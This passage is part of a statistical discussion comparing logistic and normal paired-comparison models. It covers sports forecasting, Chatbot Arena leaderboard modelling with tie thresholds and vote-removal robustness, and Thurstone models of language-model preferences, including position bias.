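| Baseball | 90% | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.144 | 0.153 |
| Tennis | 30% | 0.402 | 0.340 | 0.110 | 0.115 |
| Tennis | 90% | 0.254 | 0.253 | 0.189 | 0.193 |

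The isotonic curve hardly changed the predictions for football and baseball, but it greatly improved them for tennis with few data. Both models made overconfident predictions for tennis because they had too few matches per player. Only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs of players met, and every tennis figure in the table is higher than 0.25, the maximum squared error of a 50% forecast for every match. The isotonic curve reduced the overconfidence, and a penalty on large scores might have done the same with the logistic curve. Yamasaki suggests instead that the improvement might come from correcting a misspecified curve.

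The rank correlations improved in all three sports, but by less than 0.02. Most of the improvements are statistically significant, although the significance tests treat 1,000 splits of one season as separate data sets. These experiments did not include a normal curve, but the small gains from a completely free curve suggest that switching to a normal one would change little for football or baseball.

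### Leaderboards of language models

On Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two language models to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with Bradley–Terry. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted 30 statistical models to nearly 1.4 million of these votes on 129 chatbots. All 30 use a logistic curve, including the ones they call Thurstonian, which take only their spreads and correlations from Thurstone. They cite Böckenholt for the claim that the logistic curve's heavier tails fit real data better than the normal's, but they do not test it.

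Voters called 20% of the comparisons a tie. The usual treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side, which leaves a model unable to predict ties. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a winner only if the lead, including the errors, exceeds a threshold η, so

P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ − η)

and a tie takes up the remaining probability. For two equally good chatbots, a threshold of 0.41 logits gives 20% ties. One threshold for all pairs fitted the Arena poorly, because some pairs tie much more often than others with similar scores. Ameli and colleagues therefore let the threshold depend on both chatbots, using up to 20 extra numbers for each.

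Their other extension divides each score difference by its own standard deviation, as in Thurstone's full formula. To limit the number of parameters, they build the correlations from three hidden factors. The next table shows how each addition changes the Rao–Kupper model's results. For the last two columns, they fitted the models to 90% of the data and tested them on the rest. The squared-error measure gives more weight to pairs that are compared often, while the divergence weights all pairs equally.

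| Additions | Parameters | Loss per vote, all data | Held-out error (root mean square, in votes) | Held-out divergence (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 1.0095 | 52.8 | 3.16 |
| Correlations | 646 | 1.0089 | 52.6 | 3.31 |
| Ties, 10 numbers each | 1,419 | 1.0055 | 32.7 | 3.17 |
| Ties, 20 numbers each | 2,709 | 1.0050 | 53.0 | 4.14 |
| Correlations and ties (10) | 1,935 | 1.0049 | 32.0 | 3.25 |

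With 10 numbers per chatbot, the flexible thresholds clearly improve predictions for the pairs compared most often, but not for the average pair. With 20, the model overfits. The correlations hardly improve predictions on held-out data.

Yet the correlations change the ranking more than the thresholds do. When Ameli and colleagues grouped their 30 statistical models by the similarity of their rankings, the main division was between models with and without separate spreads or correlations. But even the two most different rankings, with a Kendall correlation of 0.96, disagreed about only 2% of the pairs of chatbots, or roughly 165 out of 8,256. Most changes were among the lower-ranked chatbots, while the top of the ranking was stable.

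These additions change the ranking slightly without clearly improving predictions, so it's hard to say which order is better. The same problem would arise with a probit fit. To interpret any change in order, we need to know how firmly the votes support the original order.

Huang and colleagues, who removed the most influential votes from several leaderboards, provide a useful yardstick. These numbers of votes were enough to change the leader:

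| Leaderboard | Votes in total | Votes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena, a language model as judge | 49,938 | 9 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, models ranked 43rd and 45th beat one version of GPT-4. Without those votes, that version rose from second place to first, overtaking another version of GPT-4. MT-bench's ranking was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because of its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, but MT-bench also compares only six models.

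These are worst cases. When 1% of the votes were removed at random, the leader stayed first in every trial on the other leaderboards, but in only 77 of 100 trials on Chatbot Arena. Two models that close are practically tied, so a Thurstone fit that swapped them would not be evidence that the choice of curve matters.

The two votes would have had almost the same influence under Thurstone as under Bradley–Terry, even though the winners ranked so low, because language models on this leaderboard are closer in strength than their ranks suggest. At the time, roughly 220 points on a chess-style scale separated the top models from those ranked in the forties, which implies a win rate of about 78% for the top models. At that distance, a surprising vote has a pull of 0.78 under Bradley–Terry and 0.79 per logit under Thurstone.

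### Rankings of what a language model prefers

Researchers also use paired comparisons to study the preferences of language models themselves. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues ask models to choose between possible outcomes and examine whether the choices fit a consistent utility function. They use a Thurstone model in which each outcome has its own mean utility and variance.

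One argument for Gumbel errors applies to language models but not to people. When a prompt asks a model to answer "A" or "B", sampling the answer at the standard temperature of 1 is mathematically equivalent to adding independent standard Gumbel errors to the log-probabilities of the two labels and picking the label with the larger sum. For a fixed prompt, the choice probability is therefore exactly a logistic function of the difference between those log-probabilities.

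That difference can also depend on the wording and on which outcome comes first, so it need not equal a difference between two fixed utilities. Suppose an outcome leads by 1 logit, and coming first adds 3 logits. The better outcome then wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it wins 55% of the time, compared with 73% without the bias. As a function of the lead, this average is a mixture of two shifted logistic curves, like the one Kallus used to test policies, and neither standard model describes it well if the bias is large.

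The separate variances can change a ranking more than the curve does. They allow for outcomes that a language model judges inconsistently, perhaps because the description is vague. Suppose outcome X has a mean utility of 2, Z has 0.3 and Y has 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for X and Z but 2 for Y. Z beats Y 56% of the time. X beats Z 99% of the time but beats Y only 83% of the time, because Y's larger spread puts it above X more often. If all pairs meet equally often, Y wins more comparisons than Z, so Bradley–Terry and a Thurstone model with equal variances both rank Y above Z. Only a model with separate variances recovers the order of the means. As with the sushi rankings, an analyst who replaced the Thurstone model of Mazeika and colleagues with ordinary Bradley–Terry would change both the curve and the treatment of vague outcomes.

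*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same Thurstone model to 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs. The study queried each pair ten times at the standard temperature, for 102,960 answers in all. It measures fit by accuracy, the share of pairs for which the Thurstone model correctly predicts the majority choice. It also quotes the earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that this accuracy "steadily increases with scale", which they take as a sign that larger language models have more coherent preferences.

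Accuracy of this kind depends only on the order of the mean utilities, not on the variances or the curve. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that a single ranking summarises the choices, but it is not evidence that the errors are normal. It would be better to compare the curves by the likelihood each gives to the ten answers per pair. With more than 100,000 answers, and enough pairs in which the model clearly prefers one scenario but doesn't always choose it, this comparison should be able to distinguish the curves.
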